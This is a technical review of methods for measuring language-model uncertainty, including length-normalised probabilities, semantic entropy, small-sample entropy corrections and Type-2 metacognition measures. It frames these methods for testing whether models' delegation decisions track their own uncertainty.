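The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) identifies this probability as one of several uncertainty measures that depend on length.

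The probability of an answer also depends on how many other ways there are to say it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how strings that express the same concept compete for a limited amount of probability. If a model gives most of its probability to "Bathtub", little is left for "Whirlpool bath", even if both would be good answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss for an answer a as

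p(G_a|q) − p(a|q)

where G_a contains every string that means the same as a. For "May 16, 2011", the loss is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. A name with only one usual spelling loses almost nothing, so it can look more certain than a date just because dates have more formats.

To correct for length, researchers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens:

(1/L) Σ_i log₂ p(a_i | q, a₁ … a_(i−1))

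Normalising by length makes the score depend on wording instead of length. Suppose a model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.25 as a one-word answer. Its length-normalised log probability is −2 bits. If the model instead writes "The meeting took place on a Thursday", with six certain words before the same uncertain one, the value is −0.29 bits, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.82, though the model is just as unsure of the day. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) calls this quantity "a fluency measure" and not a purely metacognitive signal. Across four open models answering trivia questions, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85.

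Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how uncertainty scores vary with output length for Llama 3.1 8B in translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Scores based on the probability of the whole output rose with length. Average token entropy and perplexity (2 to the power of minus the length-normalised log probability) fell with length, although both are meant to correct for it. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so at least for translation the trends reflect the measures and not the difficulty of the task.

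To correct for length, the team predicts uncertainty from length with a straight line and keeps only the difference from the prediction. Controlling for answer length in a partial correlation would do much the same. But removing the effect of length can also remove real information, because in mathematics longer solutions were more often wrong. *TokUR* (2025) similarly reports that, on mathematical reasoning, dividing log-likelihood by length made it worse at detecting errors, and length alone was a competitive predictor.

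Length matters less when all the answers are short. Kuhn and colleagues found that normalising for length had no effect on TriviaQA, where reference answers are usually a word or a short phrase, but a large effect on CoQA, where lengths vary more. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers. The short-answer science questions in the Delegate Game don't clearly belong to either category, since some models answered them in several sentences.

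### Entropy over every possible string

All the measures of a whole answer describe one answer at a time. To include the alternatives, the experimenter can treat every possible string s as an outcome:

H(S|q) = −Σ_s p(s|q) log₂ p(s|q)

Malinin and Gales (2020) developed this approach for translation and speech recognition in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. The sum has too many terms to calculate, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ strings of just five tokens. Malinin and Gales therefore estimate it from sampled outputs (Monte Carlo sequence entropy), dividing each output's log-probability by its length.

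In the date example, the string entropy is 2.12 bits, more than a question with four options can have. Part of this is disagreement about the date and part is variation in wording. If C is the group an answer belongs to, the two parts add up:

H(S|q) = H(C|q) + H(S|C,q)

Grouping identical dates leaves 1.57 bits. The other 0.55 bits come from the model's choice between "May 16, 2011" and "16 May 2011".

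Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of France. A model that answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a string entropy of 1.36 bits. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the string entropy stays the same, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.47 bits.

Variation in wording is especially harmful when a model's answer is nearly certain. A model that always gives the correct date but alternates evenly between two formats has a string entropy of 1 bit, compared with about 0.03 bits for a near-certain choice among four letters. Since this variation doesn't shrink as confidence rises, it can hide a correlation.

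An experimenter could instead prescribe a format, such as year, month and day in numbers. That removes most of the variation in wording, but a model that knows only the month has to invent a day, which creates new disagreement.

### Four groupings of the same answers

Once the answers are in groups, the entropy is

H(C|q) = −Σ_c p(c|q) log₂ p(c|q)

where p(c|q) is the total probability of all the strings in group c. The simplest estimate of p(c|q) is the share of sampled answers that fall in the group. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, point out that counting in this way also avoids the difficulties with answers of different lengths. The ten dates then give four different entropies:

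| Answers count as the same if they | Group sizes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| are identical strings | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2.12 |
| give the same date in the same detail | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.57 |
| are compatible with May 2011 | 9, 1 | 0.47 |
| give the same year | 10 | 0 |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, but depending on the rule, the question is among the most uncertain or the most certain in a set.

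### Compatible answers don't form groups

The third row of the table arbitrarily groups "2011" with "May 2011". The answer "2011" is compatible with both "May 2011" and "June 2011", but these two contradict each other, so no set of separate groups can keep all compatible answers together and all contradictory ones apart. Grouping "2011" with "June 2011" instead gives groups of eight and two and an entropy of 0.72 bits, and leaving it out gives 0.50 bits.

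The result can even depend on the order in which a program reads the answers. Suppose it compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and adds it to that group if the two are compatible. If "2011" comes first, all the other answers join its group and the entropy is zero.

Researchers disagree about how strict the rule should be. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as the same only if each implies the other, so "May 16, 2011" and "May 2011" count as different answers, which gives 1.57 bits here. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) requires only that one answer imply the other, on the grounds that an answer with extra detail can contain the same relevant information. That makes sense for "May 2011" and "May 16, 2011", but it also lets "2011" match dates in both May and June.

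Even the strict rule isn't transitive in practice, because the program that judges whether two answers mean the same thing sometimes accepts near matches. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups could therefore depend on the order of comparison, though they found no noticeable problem when they inspected the results. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groupings from two automatic methods with a person's. The methods scored between 0.60 and 0.88 on three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

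One alternative is to keep more than one grouping. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses several versions of a model to judge whether answers match, and keeps both a finer and a coarser set of groups. In a test of introspection, an experimenter could calculate the correlation between entropy and delegation under each set. The choice of grouping matters little if delegation follows entropy under both, but if it does so under only one, the experimenter would need to justify choosing that grouping.

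### How much detail the question requires

The right level of detail depends on the question. An early guide, *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, notes that "1799" is a good answer to when George Washington died and "the second millennium" is not, although both are true. Asking when he *lived* might require less precision. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) pairs questions with several correct answers, so both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are right for when Barack Obama was born.

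In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) sample 20 of a model's answers about the dates and places of a famous person's birth and death, then take the most detailed value that at least 16 of them support. If the answers disagree about the day and month of Einstein's birth but agree on 1879, the result is 1879. With the same 80% threshold, the ten answers about the software update would give "May 2011", which eight of them support, rather than "May 16, 2011", which only six support.

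This works because dates and places have a natural order from fine to coarse, which other answers often lack. Ellinger and Groh asked two people which answer in each of 200 pairs was more detailed. The two people agreed on only 68% of the pairs, and even after discussing their disagreements they could order only 162.

A game such as Ackerman's provides a better reason to choose one level over another. The model has to decide whether it is likely to get the point, so the groups should match the distinctions that affect the score. If only the exact day earns the point, a model that is certain of the year but unsure of the day has good reason to delegate, and grouping by year would hide its uncertainty. If the year is enough, counting different days as disagreement would overstate the model's uncertainty. The prompt should specify how much detail the scoring requires, because the model needs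 to know this to use its uncertainty at the right level.

### Refusals, hedges and answers with several parts

A model that replies "I don't know" ten times out of ten has an entropy of zero, the same as a model that is certain. Removing refusals before calculating entropy avoids this, but it also removes questions on which the model may be most uncertain. That further narrows the range of entropy, which is already narrow enough to be a problem for correlations. Treating "I don't know" as an ordinary answer is also unsatisfactory, because models often assign a high probability to generic replies like this, as Holtzman and colleagues found.

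Ellinger and Groh treat refusals separately from disagreement. If at least 16 of the 20 answers give a usable date or place but no value reaches the threshold, they train the model to say it doesn't know. If fewer than 16 are usable, they leave the question out. An experimenter could similarly report the share of refusals next to the entropy of the remaining answers.

Hedged answers are also hard to group. Grouping "probably May 16, 2011" with "May 16, 2011" ignores the expressed doubt, but separating them counts them as different dates. The hedge doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

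Some answers contain more than one claim. Suppose a question asks who released an update and when, and the model's answers to each part split 90 to 10 between two options, independently of the other part. Each part then has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the whole answer has 0.94. Questions with more parts therefore tend to have higher entropy, even if the model is equally confident about each part. An answer such as "May or June 2011" raises the problem of compatibility again, because it is compatible with both "May 2011" and "June 2011", which contradict each other.

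### Comparing entropies across questions

A correlation between entropy and delegation compares different questions, so a given entropy should mean roughly the same thing for all of them. Entropy can't exceed 2 bits with four lettered options, but for typed answers the maximum depends on the number of possible answers. It is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question, 3.58 bits for the month of an event, and 10.1 bits for a birthplace among the 1,092 cities in Ellinger and Groh's data.

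The differences can reverse the order of two questions ranked by entropy. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers to one question, giving an entropy of 1 bit. On another question, it gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 64 others. The entropy is then 1.07 bits, although the model strongly favours a single answer. This can't happen with four options, because a top probability of 0.9 allows at most 0.63 bits and a top probability of 0.5 requires at least 1 bit.

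Dividing each entropy by its maximum would put the questions on the same scale, but for most typed answers nobody knows the number of possible answers. Sampling doesn't provide that number, because the entropy of ten sampled answers can't exceed 3.32 bits, whether there are twelve possible answers or a thousand.

The probability of the largest group may be easier to compare. It is 0.5 and 0.9 for the two questions above, which puts them in the expected order. A model's decision whether to answer also depends more on the probability of its best answer than on how the rest is divided. But the largest group's probability still depends on the grouping, and in the date example it could be 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.

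Entropy also doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are. Ten dates on consecutive days and ten dates in different centuries both have an entropy of 3.32 bits if each date occurs once. For dates and other quantities, an experimenter could measure the spread instead, but there is no equivalent for names.

A more practical solution is to compare questions of the same type. Ellinger and Groh did this when they tested whether trained models gave vaguer answers to questions on which the original model was less confident. Within each type of question, they compared the least and most confident quarters of the answers. Ackerman's partial correlations for the factual questions already control for topic and type of answer. If he had calculated entropy for the typed answers, these controls would have removed differences in *average* entropy between, say, dates and names, but not differences in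 how widely entropy varies within each type. Ranking the questions separately by type could reduce those remaining differences.

### Turning the question into multiple choice

Offering the model four lettered options avoids most of these problems, provided the experimenter reads the probabilities of the letters, which have no synonyms. Reading the probabilities of the options' text would bring back the competition between wordings. Holtzman and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3, choosing the most populous nation in North America, ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

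Text probabilities can be corrected, but no method worked best on every set of questions. Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt, so that rare wordings weren't at a disadvantage. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues, the same correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, whereas averaging log-probabilities over length raised it to 77.2%.

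The main drawback of adding options is that they change the task. A typed answer requires recall, while a multiple-choice answer only requires the model to recognise the right option or rule out the others. In the Delegate Game, models averaged 22.8% on short-answer questions and 48% on multiple-choice questions. If they had recalled 22.8% of the multiple-choice answers and guessed randomly among four options on the rest, they would have scored about 42%, so the options seem to have helped with more than lucky guesses. The help may be even greater, because Ackerman excluded short-answer questions that a model declined to answer, which probably raised the short-answer average.

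Adding answer options to a question can raise or lower the entropy of a model's answers. A model with only a vague memory of a date might type a different one each time, but choose confidently if three of the four options are implausible. A model that always types the same wrong date has zero entropy, but its answers might vary if it has to choose from four options that don't include that date. The entropy of a multiple-choice answer therefore depends partly on which wrong options are offered.

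Even so, recognition is sometimes more practical to measure. Ellinger and Groh used sampled answers for dates and places, but switched to recognition for a more varied set of questions because grouping the answers would have required separate rules for each type. They compared each correct answer with 20 wrong ones of the same type and level of detail, and counted it as recognised only if the model gave it a higher average log-probability than all 20. The result doesn't depend on how people would group the model's own answers, but it can't show whether the model would have produced the right answer without seeing it.

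On a multiple-choice question, a model has to judge whether it can pick out the answer, while on a free-text question it has to judge whether it can produce it. Because Ackerman's question sets come in both formats, an experimenter could correlate a model's entropy on the multiple-choice version of a question with its decision to delegate the typed version. If the correlation survived the controls for surface cues, it would suggest that the model uses the same information about whether it knows the fact in both formats. If there were no correlation, the model might still be judging its recall well, since the entropy would have come from a test of recognition.

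## Estimating entropy over meanings from sampled answers

Once experimenters have chosen a rule for which answers count as the same, they can estimate the model's uncertainty by asking a question several times and comparing the answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and called the result semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a fuller version in *Nature* (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024) that also covers models that don't release token probabilities. In thinking mode, every sampled answer comes from a new trace, so the method estimates the marginal answer entropy, not the near-zero entropy at the end of one trace. The usual ten samples give only a rough estimate, which is least informative when the model is nearly certain.

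### How semantic entropy works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample: ask the model the same question n times at a temperature above zero.
2. Group: put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Estimate the probability of each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those probabilities.

A second model judges whether one answer entails another. It can be a small model trained for the task, such as DeBERTa, or a general language model such as GPT-3.5, which Farquhar and colleagues chose because its judgements agreed well with people's. The input must include the question, since "Paris" on its own isn't a statement that can entail anything. To save work, the grouping program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none match.

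Step 3 has two versions. The probability-weighted version adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings s in each group c and divides by the total for all the sampled strings:

p(c|q) ≈ Σ_(s in c) p(s|q) / Σ_s p(s|q)

The counting version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of the n samples that fall in the group:

p(c|q) ≈ n_c / n

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" with probability 0.60, "It's Canberra" with 0.15, "Sydney" with 0.20 and "Melbourne" with 0.05. The true entropy over meanings is 0.99 bits. Ten samples might contain "Canberra" six times, "It's Canberra" twice and "Sydney" twice. Counting the samples with each meaning gives groups of eight and two and an entropy of 0.72 bits. Adding the probabilities of the distinct wordings in each group, then rescaling them to sum to one, gives 0.79 and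 0.21 and an entropy of 0.74 bits. Both estimates are too low because "Melbourne" was never sampled.

Each distinct string should enter the weighted sum only once. If repeats are counted, a common string gains weight from both its probability and its frequency, and the estimate in this example falls to 0.45 bits. Farquhar and colleagues also correct the string probabilities for length, though they acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification.

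In practice the two versions usually agree. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* found that they produced almost identical group probabilities on average, although weighting helped when a very rare answer appeared in a small sample. In thinking mode, the experimenter should count answers, because the weighted version needs the probability of an answer over all possible traces, and the token probabilities give only its probability after one trace.

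### The original tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. The six models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now several generations old. For each question, they sampled ten sentence-length answers to calculate the entropy and one more at a temperature of 0.1 to mark as right or wrong. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings.

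The method is meant to detect what the team calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It isn't suited to errors that a model has learned and repeats every time. The team suggests that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier research had claimed, but are unaware of it. However, an outside program calculated the entropy by comparing ten answers, so a test of introspection has to determine whether the model itself has access to the same information.

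The team sampled at temperature 1 but limited each token to the smallest set of most likely candidates whose combined probability reached 0.9. If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.92, this rule selects it every time, and an alternative with a probability of 0.08 never appears. In such a test, the restriction would remove some of the small differences between near-certain answers that the experimenter is trying to measure. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* did not use this restriction.

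### What ten samples can miss

A plug-in estimate calculates entropy from observed shares. It is too low on average, mainly because it assigns zero probability to groups missing from the sample. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) gives an extreme example in which 1,000 draws from a distribution with 1,000 possible outcomes produced only 141 of them. Ten samples can miss a group even when there are only a few groups. If a question has five possible answers with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the rarest will appear less than once in ten samples on average.

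For K groups and n samples, the average shortfall is roughly

(K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

The shortfall is 0.22 bits for four groups and ten samples, and 0.07 bits for two groups. Miller's correction adds it back. When K, the number of groups, is unknown, as with typed answers, the usual solution is to use the number of groups observed, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes. In the Canberra example, this adds 0.07 bits to an estimate that is 0.27 bits too low.

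A shortfall of the same size on every question wouldn't affect a correlation with the model's decisions, but random error would, and it is usually larger than the shortfall. The table shows the results, calculated from the binomial distribution, of counting ten samples when a question has only two possible answers.

| Probability of the likelier answer | True entropy (bits) | Average estimate | SD of the estimate | Chance that all ten agree |
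|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 90% |
| 0.997 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 97% |

With ten samples, the estimated entropy is zero if all the answers agree and at least 0.47 bits if any differ. When the true entropy is 0.08 bits, the estimate is therefore zero about nine times out of ten and far too high the rest of the time.

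Ten identical answers are also weak evidence of certainty. A model that gives its preferred answer with probability 0.74 will give it ten times in a row about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, a unanimous result rules out only disagreement rates above about 26%. At that rate, the entropy would be 0.83 bits even if there were only one alternative answer. Twenty identical answers lower the limit to 14%, and a hundred lower it to 3%.

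### Corrections for small samples

A small sample of answers can miss some meanings. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate species diversity from a small catch. The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of the unseen meanings as the share of sampled answers whose meaning appears only once. If nine answers agree and one differs, that share is 10%. The Chao–Shen estimator scales down the observed probabilities to make room for unseen meanings, then gives extra weight to observed meanings that a small sample could easily have missed. In this example, it raises the entropy estimate from 0.47 to 0.76 bits.

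*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* combines this approach with a second estimate of the number of groups, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. The paper tested the combined correction on five models and four sets of questions, using a 100-sample estimate in place of the true entropy. The correction was closer to that estimate than plain counting in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80. Assuming natural-log units, the typical error fell from 1.9 bits to 1.3, which is still large. For Gemma 3 12B on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge question set, the mean squared error fell from 0.09 to 0.06, or from about 0.43 bits to 0.35 in typical error.

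McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the unseen probability by assuming a value for it, scaling down the probabilities of the observed groups to match, and calculating how much probability a sample of that size would miss on average. They choose the value for which the assumed and calculated amounts are equal. They simulated ten samples from each of 72 distributions, 1,000 times. When there were more groups than samples, their method had the lowest average error for every type of distribution. With ten groups or fewer, it had the lowest or second-lowest for all but one type.

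McCabe and Huang note that no estimator is unbiased in general, and that reducing the bias tends to increase the variance. When the model is nearly certain, the lower bias isn't worth the added variance. The Chao–Shen estimator leaves the entropy at zero when all the sampled answers agree, but raises it when one differs. This widens the gap between the two outcomes by more than half, even though they may differ only by chance. Something similar happened with Gemma 3 12B on three questions, where a very rare answer appeared among the first ten samples. After a hundred samples, the corrected entropy was still about ten times the uncorrected value.

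Most of these corrections leave a unanimous result unchanged. Miller's correction adds nothing when only one group is observed, the Good–Turing estimate is zero when no answer is in a group by itself, and the equation in *SENECA* then has zero as its only solution. Any method that uses only the counts must give all unanimous questions the same value. The combined correction can raise the entropy above zero because its second estimate of the number of groups depends on how strongly the answers entail one another. That estimate can exceed one even when all the answers fall into a single group.

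### When the grouping is wrong

Grouping mistakes can raise or lower the entropy, and sampling more answers doesn't remove them. They matter most when the true entropy is near zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* checks grouping on questions where a person judged all of GPT-4o-mini's answers to mean the same. A small entailment model's judgments matched the person's on 89% of the pairs of answers, and a general language model's matched on 80%. Every mismatch on these questions adds false uncertainty. Wrongly separating one answer out of ten from the rest splits 20% of the pairs and raises the entropy from zero to 0.47 bits.

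Short factual answers often differ in detail without contradicting each other. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it gave the correct full date twice and just the correct year once. The program that grouped answers by meaning put the year in a separate group and classed the answer as a likely confabulation.

The groups can also depend on the order of the answers. An experimenter can check for this by shuffling the answers and grouping them again, which doesn't require new samples.

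Liu removes the dependence on order by having a language model judge whether each pair of answers means the same thing. The judgements form a network that links answers the model judged to have the same meaning. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the network to find groups of answers with many links inside them and few between them, so one wrong judgement needn't split or merge groups. Liu proves that the estimate converges on the true entropy as the number of answers, n, grows. The error from grouping shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the error from sampling.

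Liu tested this on artificial sentences listing a person's hobbies, with 30 to 70 sentences in two or three groups of known size. With four of the six judges, the average error was never above 0.08. With Llama 3.2, the average error was between 0.26 and 0.49 because it recognised only 17% of the matching pairs. The method worked well when the judge linked matching pairs at least 40 percentage points more often than non-matching ones.

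These tests don't cover the case that matters most in thinking mode, where a near-certain model might give a different answer once in a hundred attempts. The smallest group in any of the tests contained a fifth of the sentences. The proof also assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. If a judge always separates a date from its year, it makes the same mistake on every pair, and clustering can't average it out.

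Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, use embeddings instead of an entailment model. They turn each answer, together with its question, into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. Their program tries sorting these lists into different numbers of groups, rejects any grouping with a loosely packed group, and favours those whose groups are compact and far apart. The method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

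The margins were small. For Falcon 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.796, against 0.791 for ordinary semantic entropy, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The team also tuned two thresholds separately for each combination to maximise AUROC, which requires knowing which answers are right, information the original method doesn't use. All four models were older and had about 7 billion parameters.

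A more serious problem for near-certain answers is that the program starts with two groups unless the embeddings are practically identical. As Raveendran and colleagues describe the procedure, ten differently worded answers that all mean "Canberra" would end up in at least two groups and have an entropy above zero. This may do little harm when looking for errors, but it would add noise to a test on questions that a model answers consistently.

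### When all the answers agree

A reasoning model's free-text answers can have low entropy and also lack a fixed set of outcomes. The model may reach the same conclusion in all ten traces, so the semantic entropy is zero after correct grouping. If this happens on every question, the correlation between entropy and delegation is undefined.

A model's sampled answers can also all agree and be wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, warn that nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong in some data sets. Their own results show this for one of four combinations of model and question set, and in the other three between 14% and 25% of unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy gives every unanimous answer the same score, so its AUROC on these answers is exactly 0.5. This is reasonable for a measure of how much answers vary, but the model might be less confident on some of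 these questions than on others and delegate accordingly, and entropy couldn't reveal it.

Semantic Energy keeps the sampling and grouping but replaces probabilities with the model's raw scores. The softmax keeps only the differences between scores. Scores of 2.64, 1.39, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 12.64, 11.39, 10 and 10. The idea behind the method is that the overall level also carries information, because a model tends to give higher scores to material that resembles its training data. The energy of a token is its score with the sign reversed. For a group C, the method averages the energy over the T tokens of each answer, adds the results and divides by the number of samples n:

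U(C) = −(1/n) Σ_(answers in C) (1/T) Σ_t z_t

Here z_t is the score of the token that the model wrote at position t. A lower energy means higher confidence.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, using English trivia questions and short factual questions in Chinese. The table gives the AUROC for all questions and then for those with unanimous answers.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic Energy, all | Semantic Energy, unanimous | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
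|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

So unanimous answers differ in a way that the scores partly capture. An average AUROC of 0.63 is still weak, though, and any measure with some information would beat 0.5. The team compared Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy. Comparing it with the average token probability would have shown whether the level of the scores, which the softmax discards, adds any information.

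Ma and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on the Chinese questions, using only the tokens of the response and not the trace, and report results consistent with the rest. By the time the model writes its response, though, the scores may mostly reflect how clearly the trace stated the answer. A more basic weakness is that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to make their overall level meaningful. Ma and colleagues accept that the scores resemble energies only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise models. An experimenter could still use the method to look for differences among questions whose sampled answers all agree, provided the model's raw scores are available.

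### The cost of sampling traces

In thinking mode, every sample requires a full trace, although only the final answers are grouped. Suppose an experiment samples ten answers to each of 500 questions. If a direct answer takes 20 tokens, the total is 100,000 tokens. If traces on hard questions average an assumed 8,000 tokens, the total is 40 million, which would cost $400 at an assumed price of $10 per million. With traces of 1,373 tokens, the length Welch and colleagues measured on visual mathematics, the total would be about 7 million.

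Grouping the answers adds much less to the cost than generating them. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all differ. With two entailment checks per comparison, 500 questions require between 9,000 and 45,000 checks. At roughly 100 tokens per check, grouping uses at most 4.5 million tokens, nearly all of them input tokens, which are usually cheaper than output tokens. Xia and colleagues also conclude that most of the cost of such methods comes from the number of times the model has to answer.

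These sums are manageable for one model, but they grow quickly if the experimenter wants to measure near-certain answers more precisely. A hundred samples per question would take 400 million tokens and cost $4,000 per model, and Ackerman tested 17 models. The length limit also needs to be high enough for the traces to finish, because discarding those that reach it could remove the attempts in which the model had the most difficulty and make it look more consistent than it is.

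### Predicting semantic entropy from activations

Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from a model's activations. They sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated the entropy, and labelled it high or low using the threshold that best divided the values into two clusters. They trained a linear predictor, or probe, to predict the label from the activations in a single run. Once trained, the probe works on new questions without extra samples.

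The probes worked both at the end of an answer and at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On unfamiliar types of question, they detected errors better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right. They were less accurate than sampling ten answers.

This is evidence for the first link that a test of introspection assumes, because it shows that the model already contains information about how much its answers will vary before it answers. It doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probes are also a poor substitute for sampling in thinking mode. Kossen and colleagues trained them on answers of a few words or a single sentence. In thinking mode, a probe at the end of the question would have to predict where traces of several thousand tokens will lead. Training such a probe would require sampling those traces first, and it would learn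 any errors in the sampled entropies.

### Whether the estimates are precise enough

Ten samples are too few to measure a model's uncertainty about an individual question. Estimating a correlation across hundreds of questions takes fewer samples per question, because random errors partly average out. How well this works depends on how much the model's actual uncertainty varies between questions.

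If the likelier of two answers has a probability of 0.70 on a third of the questions, 0.90 on another third and 0.99 on the rest, the figures in the binomial table imply that real differences between questions account for 64% of the variance in the ten-sample entropy estimates. A true correlation of 0.5 between entropy and the model's decisions would then appear as 0.40. If the three probabilities are instead 0.95, 0.99 and 0.997, as they might be after reasoning, the share falls to 19% and the observed correlation to 0.22.

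With 500 questions, a test would almost always detect either of these, but it would be more likely to miss a weaker relationship. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.16 in the first set, giving the test a power of about 95%, and as 0.09 in the second, giving it a power of about 48%. These calculations assume that the answers are grouped perfectly. Wrongly separating a few typed answers could add more noise than the sampling does.

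When the number of traces is fixed, asking more questions usually helps more than sampling each question more often. In the first set, 1,000 questions with five samples each would raise the power from 95% to 99%, but the model would have to make twice as many delegation decisions. The observed correlation would fall to about 0.13, so the experimenter would need a reliability estimate to interpret its size.

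The experimenter can get that estimate from the samples by splitting the ten answers to each question into two sets of five, calculating an entropy for each set and correlating the two entropies across questions. In the first example, this correlation would be about 0.44. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts it into a reliability of 0.61 for all ten answers, close to the 0.64 calculated directly.

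A small trial can show whether the full experiment is worthwhile. Five traces for each of 50 questions would take about 2 million tokens under the same assumptions. If the five answers match on nearly every question, the experimenter should look for questions on which the model's conclusions vary before generating thousands more traces.

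## Judging confidence by whether the answer was correct

An experimenter can also test a model's confidence by checking whether it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, which doesn't require calculating the entropy of its answers. The test needs one answer per question, a confidence score and a way to mark the answer. Marking a typed answer only requires comparing it with the reference answer, not sorting all the model's possible answers into groups. Psychologists assess human metacognition in the same way, and most of the statistics come from their work.

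### The Type-2 ROC curve

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, distinguishes two kinds of judgement. A Type-1 judgement is about the world, such as whether a faint light appeared on a screen. A Type-2 judgement is about whether the Type-1 judgement was right. To assess Type-2 judgements, researchers set a confidence threshold and calculate two rates:

- Hit rate: the share of right answers with confidence above the threshold.
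- False-alarm rate: the share of wrong answers with confidence above the threshold.

The Type-2 ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. In the earlier example, the two right answers had confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and the two wrong answers had 0.7 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.8, the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is zero. At 0.65 both rates are 50%, and at 0.5 the hit rate rises to 100% while the false-alarm rate stays at 50%. The area under this curve is the AUROC, which is again 0.75.

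AUROC requires no assumption about the distribution of confidence, and it doesn't change if the model becomes more confident about everything, as long as its confidence still ranks the answers in the same order. A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy lacks this advantage, and Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that response biases can distort it. The same concern applies to the correctness measure in the Delegate Game.

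However, *HMeta-d* points out that AUROC depends on how well the person or model performs the task itself. A difference in AUROC between two models may therefore reflect how much they know rather than how well they monitor their own knowledge.

### Meta-d′

Meta-d′ is meant to correct for task performance. It applies to tasks with two alternatives, such as judging whether a light appeared on the left or the right. The theory behind it assumes that each trial gives the observer internal evidence, whose values follow one bell curve when the light is on the left and another, equally wide, when it is on the right. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′. An ideal observer picks the more likely side, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the midpoint between the centres.

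With a d′ of 1, this observer is right 69% of the time and has a Type-2 AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 84% and 0.80. The observer uses the evidence perfectly in both cases, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from task difficulty.

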